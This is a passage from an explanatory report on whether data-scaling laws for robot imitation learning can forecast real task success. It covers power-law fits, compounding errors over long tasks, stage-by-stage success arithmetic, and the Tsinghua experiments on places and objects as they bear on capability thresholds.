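# Do data-scaling laws predict what robots can do? Task success, forecasts and regulatory thresholds

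## Scaling laws, robot learning and capability thresholds

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. To get one for data, researchers train the same kind of model several times on increasing amounts of data, measure the error each time and fit a curve through the points. Language-model developers have planned around such curves for years, and roboticists have more recently fitted similar ones for robots that pour water, sort cards and roll up shirts. If the curves hold, they also matter outside robotics, for example to an economist forecasting when machines will take over some kind of physical work, or to an official drafting a rule that should take effect when they do.

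### The curve and its exponent

The commonest shape is a power law:

error = a × D^(−α)

Here D is the amount of training data, a is a constant that depends on the problem, and α is the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls as data grows. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity by the same factor.

The exponent α largely determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. Multiplying the data by k divides the error by k^α, so halving the error requires k^α = 2, or k = 2^(1/α). That is 4 times the data when α = 0.5 and 1,024 times when α = 0.1. Halving the error again requires the same factor, for a total of 16 times the original data in the first case and about a million times in the second.

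Measured exponents tend to be small, which means that reducing error takes a lot more data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same datasets. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they mostly found values between 0.07 and 0.35. At those values, halving the error takes between about 7 and 20,000 times as much data, depending on the problem. Better model designs reduced the error but didn't change the exponent, so each further halving still required the same multiple of data.

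A pure power law brings the error as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough data. Real tasks seldom allow that, so a second version adds a constant:

error = a × D^(−α) + c

The constant c is the error floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind is added. It can come from a model too small to absorb more, or from randomness in the data. Even a modest floor increases the data needed to reduce the total error. If the error is 0.15, of which 0.05 is floor, and α is 0.5, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times if there were no floor.

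A curve with a floor and a curve without one can look much the same over the measured range. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, acknowledges that a floor exists for its robots but leaves it out of the formula because six data points were too few to justify fitting a third parameter. A robot scaling law may therefore lack a floor only because there were too few data points to fit one.

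Some robot studies use a third shape, the log-linear fit:

error = a − b × ln(D)

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) fitted error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D) to models that learned from video of human hands, where D is the amount of data. Under this log-linear fit, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount. The paper gives D in hours, which cannot be right, since the error would turn negative at about 3,000 hours and the data run to 20,000. If D is in thousands of hours, the values are sensible, at 0.024 for 1,000 hours and about 0.015 for 20,000. Even then, the error would reach zero at around three million hours, so the fit cannot hold indefinitely.

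### How robots learn from demonstrations

Most of the robots in these studies learn by imitation. A person performs a task while cameras and other sensors record images and the movement of the arm or hand. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the training loop. The model receives the images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next movement, for instance as joint angles. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. The recordings can come from several sources, and the differences between these sources will be important later.

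Teleoperation is the oldest source. A person uses controls to steer a real robot through the task, so every recorded movement is one the robot can make. This is slow and expensive because each hour ties up a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Hand-held grippers let people collect demonstrations without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known design (UMI), a portable gripper with a camera at the wrist that a person can carry into any kitchen or office. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video. The Tsinghua group collected its demonstrations this way and found about 90% of them valid; the reconstruction can work poorly in places with little visual texture. A UMI device cannot record the joint commands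 of any particular robot, and a person can move the gripper in ways that a robot arm cannot follow. *VISTA* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether each recorded motion is physically plausible.

Video of human hands is even cheaper. Paxton's *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (2026) reports that the company Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of first-person footage of people cleaning, doing assembly work and stocking shops. But human hands differ from robot hands, and ordinary video doesn't record movement in a form that a robot can use. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate 21 points on each hand in every frame and convert them into joint positions for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Much of the benefit seems to come from that conversion. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that adding first-person video without movement labels to a model's training improved performance only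 a little, while labels for the motion of the arm helped more.

Once built, a simulation can train robots without people or physical robots. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *robot startups are trying everything*, describes how Figure taught a humanoid to walk by having a virtual copy try millions of times, which Figure said produced "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". The skill carried over to the physical machine. Handling objects is harder to simulate, and Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, points to contact and friction, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

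The models trained on this data are increasingly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. As Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to produce actions. Pretraining uses broad data, often from many robots and from people, and post-training adapts the resulting model to one robot or task. Zheng and colleagues pretrained on 20,854 hours of human video, added a bridging stage with about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings in matching scenes, and finished with 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most tasks. Their scaling curve varies only the hours of human video used in pretraining, so it measures the value of more human video for a robot that will still get its 100 demonstrations,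 not the value of data in general.

Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models move a robot arm by planning the task and writing control code rather than by imitation, so a curve fitted to demonstrations would not necessarily reflect that kind of progress.

### Why robot data has to be made

To train language models, developers gathered and cleaned books, web pages and code that people had already written for other purposes. Robots, however, need images paired with movements, and *Teach and Grow* (2026) argues that this data does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. The moments most useful for training, such as a slipping grasp or a near collision, are also the least likely to appear in a set of successful demonstrations.

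Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth. Newer datasets are larger. *WLA³* (2026) describes a training set of 84,100 hours, or nearly ten years, drawn from robots, hand-held devices, simulation and human video. Lightwheel's release, which shows people rather than robots, comes to more than eleven years. The ratio is still around ten thousand to one. By another count, in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the pooled research collection Open X-Embodiment, with over a million robot recordings, amounts to roughly 1/200,000 of a large language model's training text.

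These ratios compare the amount of data available for robots and for language, but nobody has shown that a useful robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg's remark that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away at current rates also assumes that the rate of data collection stays fixed, though it has plainly been rising. A scaling law would be more useful than either comparison because it is an attempt to measure how much data a given level of performance requires.

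Robot data is made to order, so a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied. Vedder observes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every new page from a web crawl added something novel, if only a new kind of typo. With robot data, someone chooses the rooms, the objects, the tasks and now also the workforce. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on a startup that recruits gig workers to film physical work from their own point of view. A collector can double a dataset by sending people into new homes or by having them fold the same towel twice as often.

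### What counts as more data

The size of a robot dataset therefore depends on the unit counted. *EgoDex* (2025), a collection of tabletop hand movements, contains 829 hours of video, 338,000 demonstrations of about nine seconds each, and 194 tasks. Each of these counts would put it at a different point on a graph of dataset size.

Hours of recording are a suitable measure for large mixtures of video, while demonstrations count attempts at a task. The number of distinct places and objects measures variety, which probably matters most for a robot that has to work somewhere new. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, performance in unfamiliar settings improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same places helped at first and then stopped helping, so whether the experiments show a scaling law depends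 on how the data is measured.

Converting between the counts is hard because published works report data in different ways. Kadam and Parsa surveyed 43 works on robot manipulation and found that only 16 gave a single number of robot episodes. Others gave hours, or phrases like "thousands of hours". Anyone fitting one curve to results from several papers has to guess the missing conversions.

### What counts as performance

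Studies also differ in what they plot on the vertical axis. The easiest measure to obtain is action-prediction error, the gap between the movement a model predicts and the movement recorded in demonstrations held out of training. Zheng and colleagues computed it on 2,000 held-out recordings of people, averaging the squared difference between predicted and actual wrist and hand motion. The test doesn't require a robot to move, so a team can repeat it thousands of times.

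A progress score grades a real or simulated attempt between 0 and 1, giving credit for finishing part of the task. When Zheng and colleagues had a robot unscrew a bottle cap, they gave 0.1 for grasping the bottle, 0.5 for at least three continuous turns, 0.2 for getting the cap off and 0.2 for setting it on the table. A robot that grasps the bottle and completes the turns but never gets the cap off scores 0.6.

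That attempt adds nothing to the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. The two measures can differ widely. The model in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* averaged 87.5% on progress and 65.0% on success across the same four tasks. Success also can't be calculated from progress alone. The Tsinghua group's water-pouring robot scored 0.922 and succeeded in 85% of trials, while its charger-unplugging robot scored 0.887 and succeeded in 90%.

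Researchers have a fair reason to fit curves to progress scores rather than success rates. With 20 trials per task, a common number, one lucky attempt moves the success rate by five percentage points, and two robots that fail every trial both score zero even if one gets much further through the task. But customers and people worried about misuse care whether a robot can finish a task, such as taking the cap off a bottle. Success rate is therefore the measure closest to most economic and safety questions, but it is also the hardest to collect in bulk.

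### From a curve to a trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which people expect a risk or an economic effect to change. "Robots that can clear an unfamiliar kitchen without help" is a loose threshold until someone specifies the kitchens and the acceptable failure rate. A regulatory trigger is a measurable condition that brings a legal or policy duty into force, such as a duty to run safety tests or notify an agency. A legislature worried about ability may still tie the duty to something easier to measure, such as the computation used in training.

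To get from robot data to a trigger, an argument has to pass through four steps:

1. More data lowers action-prediction error, along a curve that a formula can describe.
2. Lower prediction error brings a higher success rate on real tasks.
3. The curve continues beyond the measured range, so that it gives the data needed for a chosen success rate, and the pace of data collection turns that amount into a date.
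4. The forecast is reliable enough, and the measurement repeatable enough, for a law or a company's safety policy to rest a duty on it.

The Tsinghua group fitted its curve directly to progress scores on real robots rather than to prediction error, because it had found that prediction error often failed to track real performance. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that the two matched closely.

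The calculation in the third step has a precedent outside robotics. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used fitted learning curves for several kinds of model to calculate how much data each would need to reach a desired error rate. Turning that amount into a date requires a further assumption about how fast the data will grow. If a dataset doubles every year and the error follows a power law with no floor, the error halves in two years when the exponent α is 0.5 and in ten when α is 0.1. Text datasets grew mostly by gathering what already existed, whereas the growth of robot datasets depends on how many people are paid to demonstrate tasks such as folding towels.

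## Why lower prediction error need not mean task success

Language-model developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text much more reliably than they can forecast its score on a particular test. Roboticists face the same problem, and they must also account for how a robot's mistakes change what it sees next.

### Predictable loss, less predictable scores

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment in text it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the formula now in widest use. Apart from the choice of letters, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give it as:

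loss = c + a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and c is the error floor.

Even this record was inconsistent at first. Kaplan's group concluded that developers should grow their models much faster than their datasets, while Hoffmann's group found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how to tune small models. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, tuning mattered most. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 training configurations at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

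Loss alone is little help in judging whether a model can pass an exam. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which performance stops being predictable. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed the computation used to train it, at each stage of turning the model's output into a mark.

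The calculation of a multiple-choice score starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the correlation between this number and training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% at the next stage, which compares the right answer with only the other listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

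Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it distributes probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between wrong options can make one answer incorrect without an opposite shift correcting another.

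Action-prediction error is also an average and probably has a similar weakness. A three-millimetre error that is harmless while a robot arm crosses a table can stop it from inserting a plug.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to relate loss to performance. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Tasks in that last group count as irregular even though the models improved on them, so 39% is the share of tasks that a simple formula could have forecast, not the share on which scale helped.

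The trends were also fragile. A developer comparing two training datasets has to measure loss on a third body of text. On one question-answering task, changing that text from ordinary web text to computer code reversed which dataset looked better. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate research projects, and three showed trends that looked different between the projects. On one of these, CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, even with the same training text. The projects differed in details like the number of answer options. All of this evidence comes from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better technique might make some of the trends less fragile.

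### How far better measurement helps

Some of the irregularity comes from how people score tests. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that such jumps can come from test sets too small to register a low score, or from the choice of metric. For example, a pass-or-fail score can stay at zero while the model gets steadily closer to passing.

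This explanation is incomplete. In the 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, a continuous measure of how accurate a model's probabilities are. It recovered little of the lost predictability because it too depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Lourie and colleagues point to breakthroughs that persisted when researchers changed the metric.

Averaging over tests also helps. Gadre's group found a clear trend in the average over dozens of benchmarks, even though single benchmarks were hard to predict. Lourie's group later found that only 18 of those same tasks were regular. Both findings can be right. The average is useful for comparing training methods, but an average over 46 jobs is little use to someone who needs a robot to take the cap off a bottle.

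A more direct reply came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy to training computation. Their formula is:

−log(accuracy) = A × C^(−α)

C is the computation, and A and α differ by benchmark. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict accuracy on twelve benchmarks at up to 6.7 times the computation. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two fitted curves add up. That makes the Tsinghua group's decision to fit progress scores directly look sensible.

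This success came under fairly strict conditions, though. The models used for the main fits shared one recipe and a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and the fits excluded every result less than 5 points above chance. The extrapolation also covered only a factor of 6.7.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed scores near chance by making the tests easier by controlled amounts, for instance by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, so that even weak models scored above zero. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. They then fitted one formula to hint size and model scale and used it to predict scores without hints. Across several model families and tests, the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, they predicted a model's score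 of 25.9% on GSM8K to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. A robot equivalent might start the arm partway through a task, so that a policy that never finishes from the beginning can still score above zero.

Other work suggests that average loss omits useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy over the first fifth of training and its loss on individual pieces of text. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though they gave the formula the true future loss. A version that used past accuracies but no loss beat the formula on nine of the ten benchmarks in the main comparison. The method works only once training has begun, so it is less useful for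 deciding how much data to collect.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 18 reasoning models would rank on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order. They then ran each model over solutions by stronger models and measured its predictions in ways that gave extra weight to important places, such as rare words. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81. Something similar may hold for robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites work in which errors on the critical parts of a demonstration tracked success better than errors on the whole demonstration.

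Lower loss can indicate greater ability, but does not guarantee it. Lourie and colleagues' *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as their training data is the same. A robotics lab may break that condition by adding simulation data or video of human hands to lower its prediction error. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes evidence that training on the target task makes performance look more predictable, and roboticists often do this before testing.

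### How small errors compound

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Roboticists measure its prediction error in situations that the demonstrator reached, but the policy has to act in situations that its own movements lead to. If a robot grips a cup too high, for example, it must then handle a badly held cup, which its demonstrations may not include. Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, because a wrong answer doesn't change the next question.

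A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a wrong movement at any one step while it is still in situations like those in the demonstrations, and let the task take T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on down to 1. The probability that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε, so:

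expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

The limit on expected mistakes grows as the square of the number of steps, T. With ε at one in a thousand, the limit is 0.21 mistakes for a 20-step task and about 20 for a 200-step task, nearly a hundred times as many.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that the learner does worse than the expert by at most T²ε. They also note that some problems reach growth of this order, which means that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

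The bound doesn't change the exponent of a scaling law, but it does change how much data a long task could need. Under the bound, a task ten times as long can have up to 100 times the task loss. If ε follows a power law with α = 0.5, offsetting that increase takes 100^(1/0.5), or 10,000 times as much data. If task loss grew only in proportion to length, the longer task would need 100 times as much. A curve of prediction error alone doesn't show which case applies.

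Quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies that learn by minimising log loss, which is higher when a policy gives less probability to the expert's actual choice. They proved that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task if the expert is consistent, all steps share one rule and the total reward has a fixed range. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

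### Why continuous movements can be harder

The proof by Foster and colleagues works best when actions are discrete, such as the moves in a board game, because a learner can then match the expert exactly. But a joint angle can take any value in a range, so a learner may get within a thousandth of the expert's angle every time and never match it. A guarantee that depends on exact matches is therefore of very little use to a roboticist.

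Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a much worse result for this case. They considered physical systems that look easy because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The learner is trained only on recordings, without a model of the physics or any practice. Its policy must also be simple, in the sense that its average action varies smoothly and depends only on the current state, and any random noise is added in the same way in every state.

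Under these conditions, on some problems the learner's error is small on the demonstrations but at least 1.05^T times as large when it acts for T steps, up to a ceiling and ignoring constants. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps.

In a simplified version of the argument, a single number x measures the robot's distance from where it should be. At each step, the physics multiplies x by ρ in one possible world and by −ρ in the other, where ρ is greater than 1, and then the robot's correction is added. The demonstrations stay at x = 0, so the sign cannot be learned from them. If the learned policy applies a correction of k times x, the deviation is multiplied at each step by k + ρ in the first world and k − ρ in the second. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has a size of at least ρ, so a tiny initial error grows exponentially in at least one of the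 two worlds.

This toy system is unstable on its own, but the full proof uses two stable systems with the same property. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both stable systems but would fail to copy the expert.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the system from their proof. As training went on, prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policies performed worse when they controlled the system. Random movements did better than every learned policy. This is direct evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions, though the researchers designed the system to be difficult. The theorem establishes that such problems exist, but not how common they are among kitchen or factory tasks.

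More data can still help. In the theorem, error on the demonstrations falls as a power law in their number, and the lower limit on the error when the robot acts includes the same term. With an exponent of α = 0.5, cancelling a factor of 130 takes about 17,000 times as much data. Two tasks with identical curves for prediction error could therefore need very different amounts of data.

The problem is worse when the physics is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in systems with enough dimensions, the factor can reach 2^T for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, however complicated the policy. But they also proved that ordinary imitation keeps the extra error under control when the recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations around the expert's path.

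### Corrective data, action chunks and practice

That hopeful result suggests recording more than clean demonstrations. Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DAgger. The policy learns from demonstrations and then runs, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached. The policy then learns again from all the data collected so far, including those corrections, and the cycle repeats. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

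With DAgger, the extra penalty grows roughly as u × T × ε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the penalty grows in proportion to T. But if a mistake is permanent, such as breaking a glass, u can be as large as T, and the penalty again grows with T².

Asking an expert to label thousands of strange situations is slow. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations can be enough. The noise pushes the system off course, so the recordings show how the expert recovers, and nobody has to run the learner and label its mistakes. On a simulated running robot, this did about as well as the more elaborate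 methods. An hour of such recordings could therefore be much more useful than an hour of flawless ones, and a curve that counts only hours would not show the difference.

A second remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several movements at once and carries them out before using new observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation, because a policy that still decides at every step, but from an older observation, gets the same theoretical reduction in compounding error. The benefit would then come from predicting actions from past states.

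In that analysis, grouping movements into chunks of k lowers the worst-case growth from 2^T to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For k = 8, the factor per step falls from 2 to 1.32, a large improvement, but the growth remains exponential.

Zhang and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that disturbances fade by themselves while the robot carries out a chunk. Under this stronger condition, long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially. They argue that many arms come close to meeting it because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards whatever position the policy requests. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested the assumption by following how errors spread from individual states. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and where the measurements gave a clear answer, errors often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training policies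 to recover from errors, which again makes corrective data relevant.

Reinforcement learning is a third way to address this problem. The robot practises and receives a reward for success, so it learns in the situations that its own mistakes produce. The theorems by Simchowitz and colleagues don't cover such practice, though they do cover reinforcement learning that uses only existing recordings. Practice isn't guaranteed to work, but it can improve a robot in ways that a curve based only on the number of demonstrations doesn't account for.

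### From single stages to whole tasks

Even without this theory, simple arithmetic shows that a robot can often fail at a long job when it usually succeeds at each stage. Suppose a job has 20 stages, such as picking up a bottle or opening a drawer, and the robot must complete all of them. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per stage, the job succeeds about 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 98%.

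Raising task success from 36% to 98% requires the failure rate per stage to fall fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%. That takes 2,500 times as much data if α = 0.5, and roughly 10^17 times as much if α = 0.1, which is more than anyone could collect.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look like a jump. The table shows an imaginary robot that initially fails 20% of the time at each stage. Its failure rate per stage follows a power law with α = 0.5, so four times the data halves it.

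| Data, relative to the start | Failure rate per stage | Average share of 20 stages done before the first failure | Whole 20-stage job | Whole 100-stage job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 12% | below 0.1% |
| 16 | 5% | 61% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 256 | 1.25% | 88% | 78% | 28% |
| 1,024 | 0.625% | 94% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tested only the 100-stage job would see almost no change while the data grew sixteenfold, then see success rise from under 1% to 28% as the data grew another sixteenfold. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. At the start, the 20-stage job succeeds about 1% of the time, so 20 trials have a 79% chance of producing no successes. The third column, which is close to a progress score, shows improvement from the start.

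For small failure rates, the whole-job figures follow a simple formula, where n is the number of stages and a is the constant in the power law for a single stage:

−ln(success rate) ≈ n × a × D^(−α)

This has the same shape as the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to language-model accuracy. Plotting the results this way on logarithmic axes removes the jump and leaves a nearly straight line. In that sense the jump is an effect of the metric, but it is still real for a customer who needs the whole job done.

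The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that stages are independent. Multiplying the rates is always correct if each rate is the chance of completing a stage given everything that happened before it. It can give the wrong answer if someone measures each stage separately, from a tidy starting position. The product can then be too high, because a poor grasp at stage 3 can make stage 4 harder. It can also be too low if failures are concentrated in the same homes. A robot that completes every stage in 95% of homes and none in the other 5% has an average success rate of 95% for each stage and 95% for the whole job, but multiplying the stage rates gives a lower figure.

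Retrying matters even more. Suppose the robot detects each failure and gets one more independent attempt. A stage that fails 5% of the time then fails only 0.25% of the time, and success on the 20-stage job rises from 36% to 95% with no new data. Failures also fall faster as data grows. Two attempts square a stage's failure rate, which doubles its scaling exponent, so halving the failures takes twice the data instead of four times.

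Krajewski and colleagues found a related pattern in programming tests that count a problem as solved if any of several attempts passes. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training. In these tests, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, and the test detects the failure. But a robot has to detect for itself that the cap is still on the bottle, and if it has knocked the bottle over, its second attempt starts from a situation the demonstrations may not include. Retrying also helps little when the cause of the failure remains, such as a transparent cup that the camera can't pick out.

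## Controlled experiments on single tasks: places, objects and precision

The arithmetic of stages and retries starts from a given failure rate. To measure how that rate falls as data grows, researchers have run controlled experiments on single tasks, changing the data while keeping the robot, the learning method and the test fixed.

### Places, objects and repeated demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* was the first systematic study of this kind on real robots. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. Most of the work went into two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drinks bottle, tips it into a mug and stands it on a coaster. The cap stayed on, so the robot never poured any water. In the other, the robot nudges a computer mouse straight if it lies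 at an angle, then picks it up and puts it on a mouse pad facing forwards.

For each task, Lin and colleagues ran three series of experiments. They varied the object in a single place, then the place with a single object, and then both together, so that each new place came with its own object. Each object, place or place-object pair had about 120 demonstrations. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, places or pairs, using all or some of the demonstrations, and tested each policy in 40 trials with objects or places that were not in its training data.

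Testers graded each stage of a trial from 0 to 3, and the total was divided by the maximum possible to give a progress score between 0 and 1. To keep the grading fair, they ran every policy in a series with the object in the same position before moving it. The policies ran in random order, and the testers didn't know which one they were grading.

The researchers then fitted a power law to the gap between each score and a perfect 1:

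gap = a × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training objects, places or pairs. The table shows the exponents and how much n would have to grow to halve the gap.

| What varied | Pouring: exponent | Pouring: growth to halve the gap | Mouse: exponent | Mouse: growth to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.703 | 2.7 times | 0.697 | 2.7 times |
| Places | 0.844 | 2.3 times | 0.466 | 4.4 times |
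| Place-object pairs | 0.579 | 3.3 times | 0.683 | 2.8 times |

These exponents are much higher than the 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues found for text, images and speech. The comparison is a little unfair, because they counted individual training examples, while Lin and colleagues counted rooms and objects, each with its own batch of demonstrations.

Performance did not follow such a law as the number of demonstrations grew. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used pouring data from 16 places, with four objects in each, and varied only the number of demonstrations. The score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, then stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 up to 6,400.

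The gains probably came more from variety than from the extra demonstrations that each new place brought. With the total held near 450 demonstrations, going from 4 pairs to 32 raised the pouring score from 0.59 to 0.77 and the mouse score from 0.39 to 0.85. Using eight times as many demonstrations with the number of pairs fixed at 32 added only about 0.10 to the pouring score and 0.075 to the mouse score.

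Based on this, Lin and colleagues proposed visiting 32 places, using a different object in each and recording 50 demonstrations per place. Once there were 16 places, extra objects in the same place did not clearly help. They tested this approach on two new tasks, folding a towel and pulling a charger out of a power strip. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar places, the robot succeeded in 85% of pouring trials, 92.5% of mouse trials, 87.5% of towel trials and 90% of charger trials.

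That result is impressive for an afternoon's work, but the percentages are rough. Each comes from 40 trials, and 34 successes in 40 is consistent with a true rate between about 71% and 93%. The averages also include places where the robots did poorly. The pouring robot succeeded every time in four of the eight places, but only twice in five attempts in another.

The recipe also relies on a vision model that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of images. The pouring robot scored 0.90 with that model, but 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch on the demonstrations alone. The robot therefore needed that earlier image data as well as demonstrations from 32 places.

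### A forecast from six data points

Lin and colleagues suggested that their formulas could predict the results of larger datasets, and gave one example. For mouse arrangement with new places and objects, the fitted constants are a = 1.263 and α = 0.683. A score of 0.99 means a gap of 0.01, so:

n = (1.263 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,191 pairs

They left the prediction for others to test, which would require 37 times as many pairs as the recipe. A company could afford to collect that many.

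The fit uses six points, the largest at 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues published their raw scores, so anyone can repeat it. An ordinary regression on those scores reproduces the figure of 1,191 pairs, but the 95% interval runs from about 190 to about 240,000. Even that interval assumes that the relationship follows a power law.

The formula seems slightly off. At one pair, it gives a gap of 1.26, which would mean a negative score. At 32 pairs, it gives 0.118, while the robot's actual gap was 0.079. By the end of the experiment, the gap was shrinking faster than the formula implies, so the estimate of 1,191 could well be too high.

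An error floor would have the opposite effect. A floor of 0.01 would make the target unreachable, because the score would always stay below 0.99. The formula includes no floor, and six data points could hardly have revealed one. Refitting the curve with a floor of 0.01 moves it by less than 0.006 anywhere between 2 and 32 pairs, far too little for 40 trials to detect.

| Fit to the same mouse scores | Pairs needed for a score of 0.99 |
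|---|---|
| Last three points only, no floor | about 175 |
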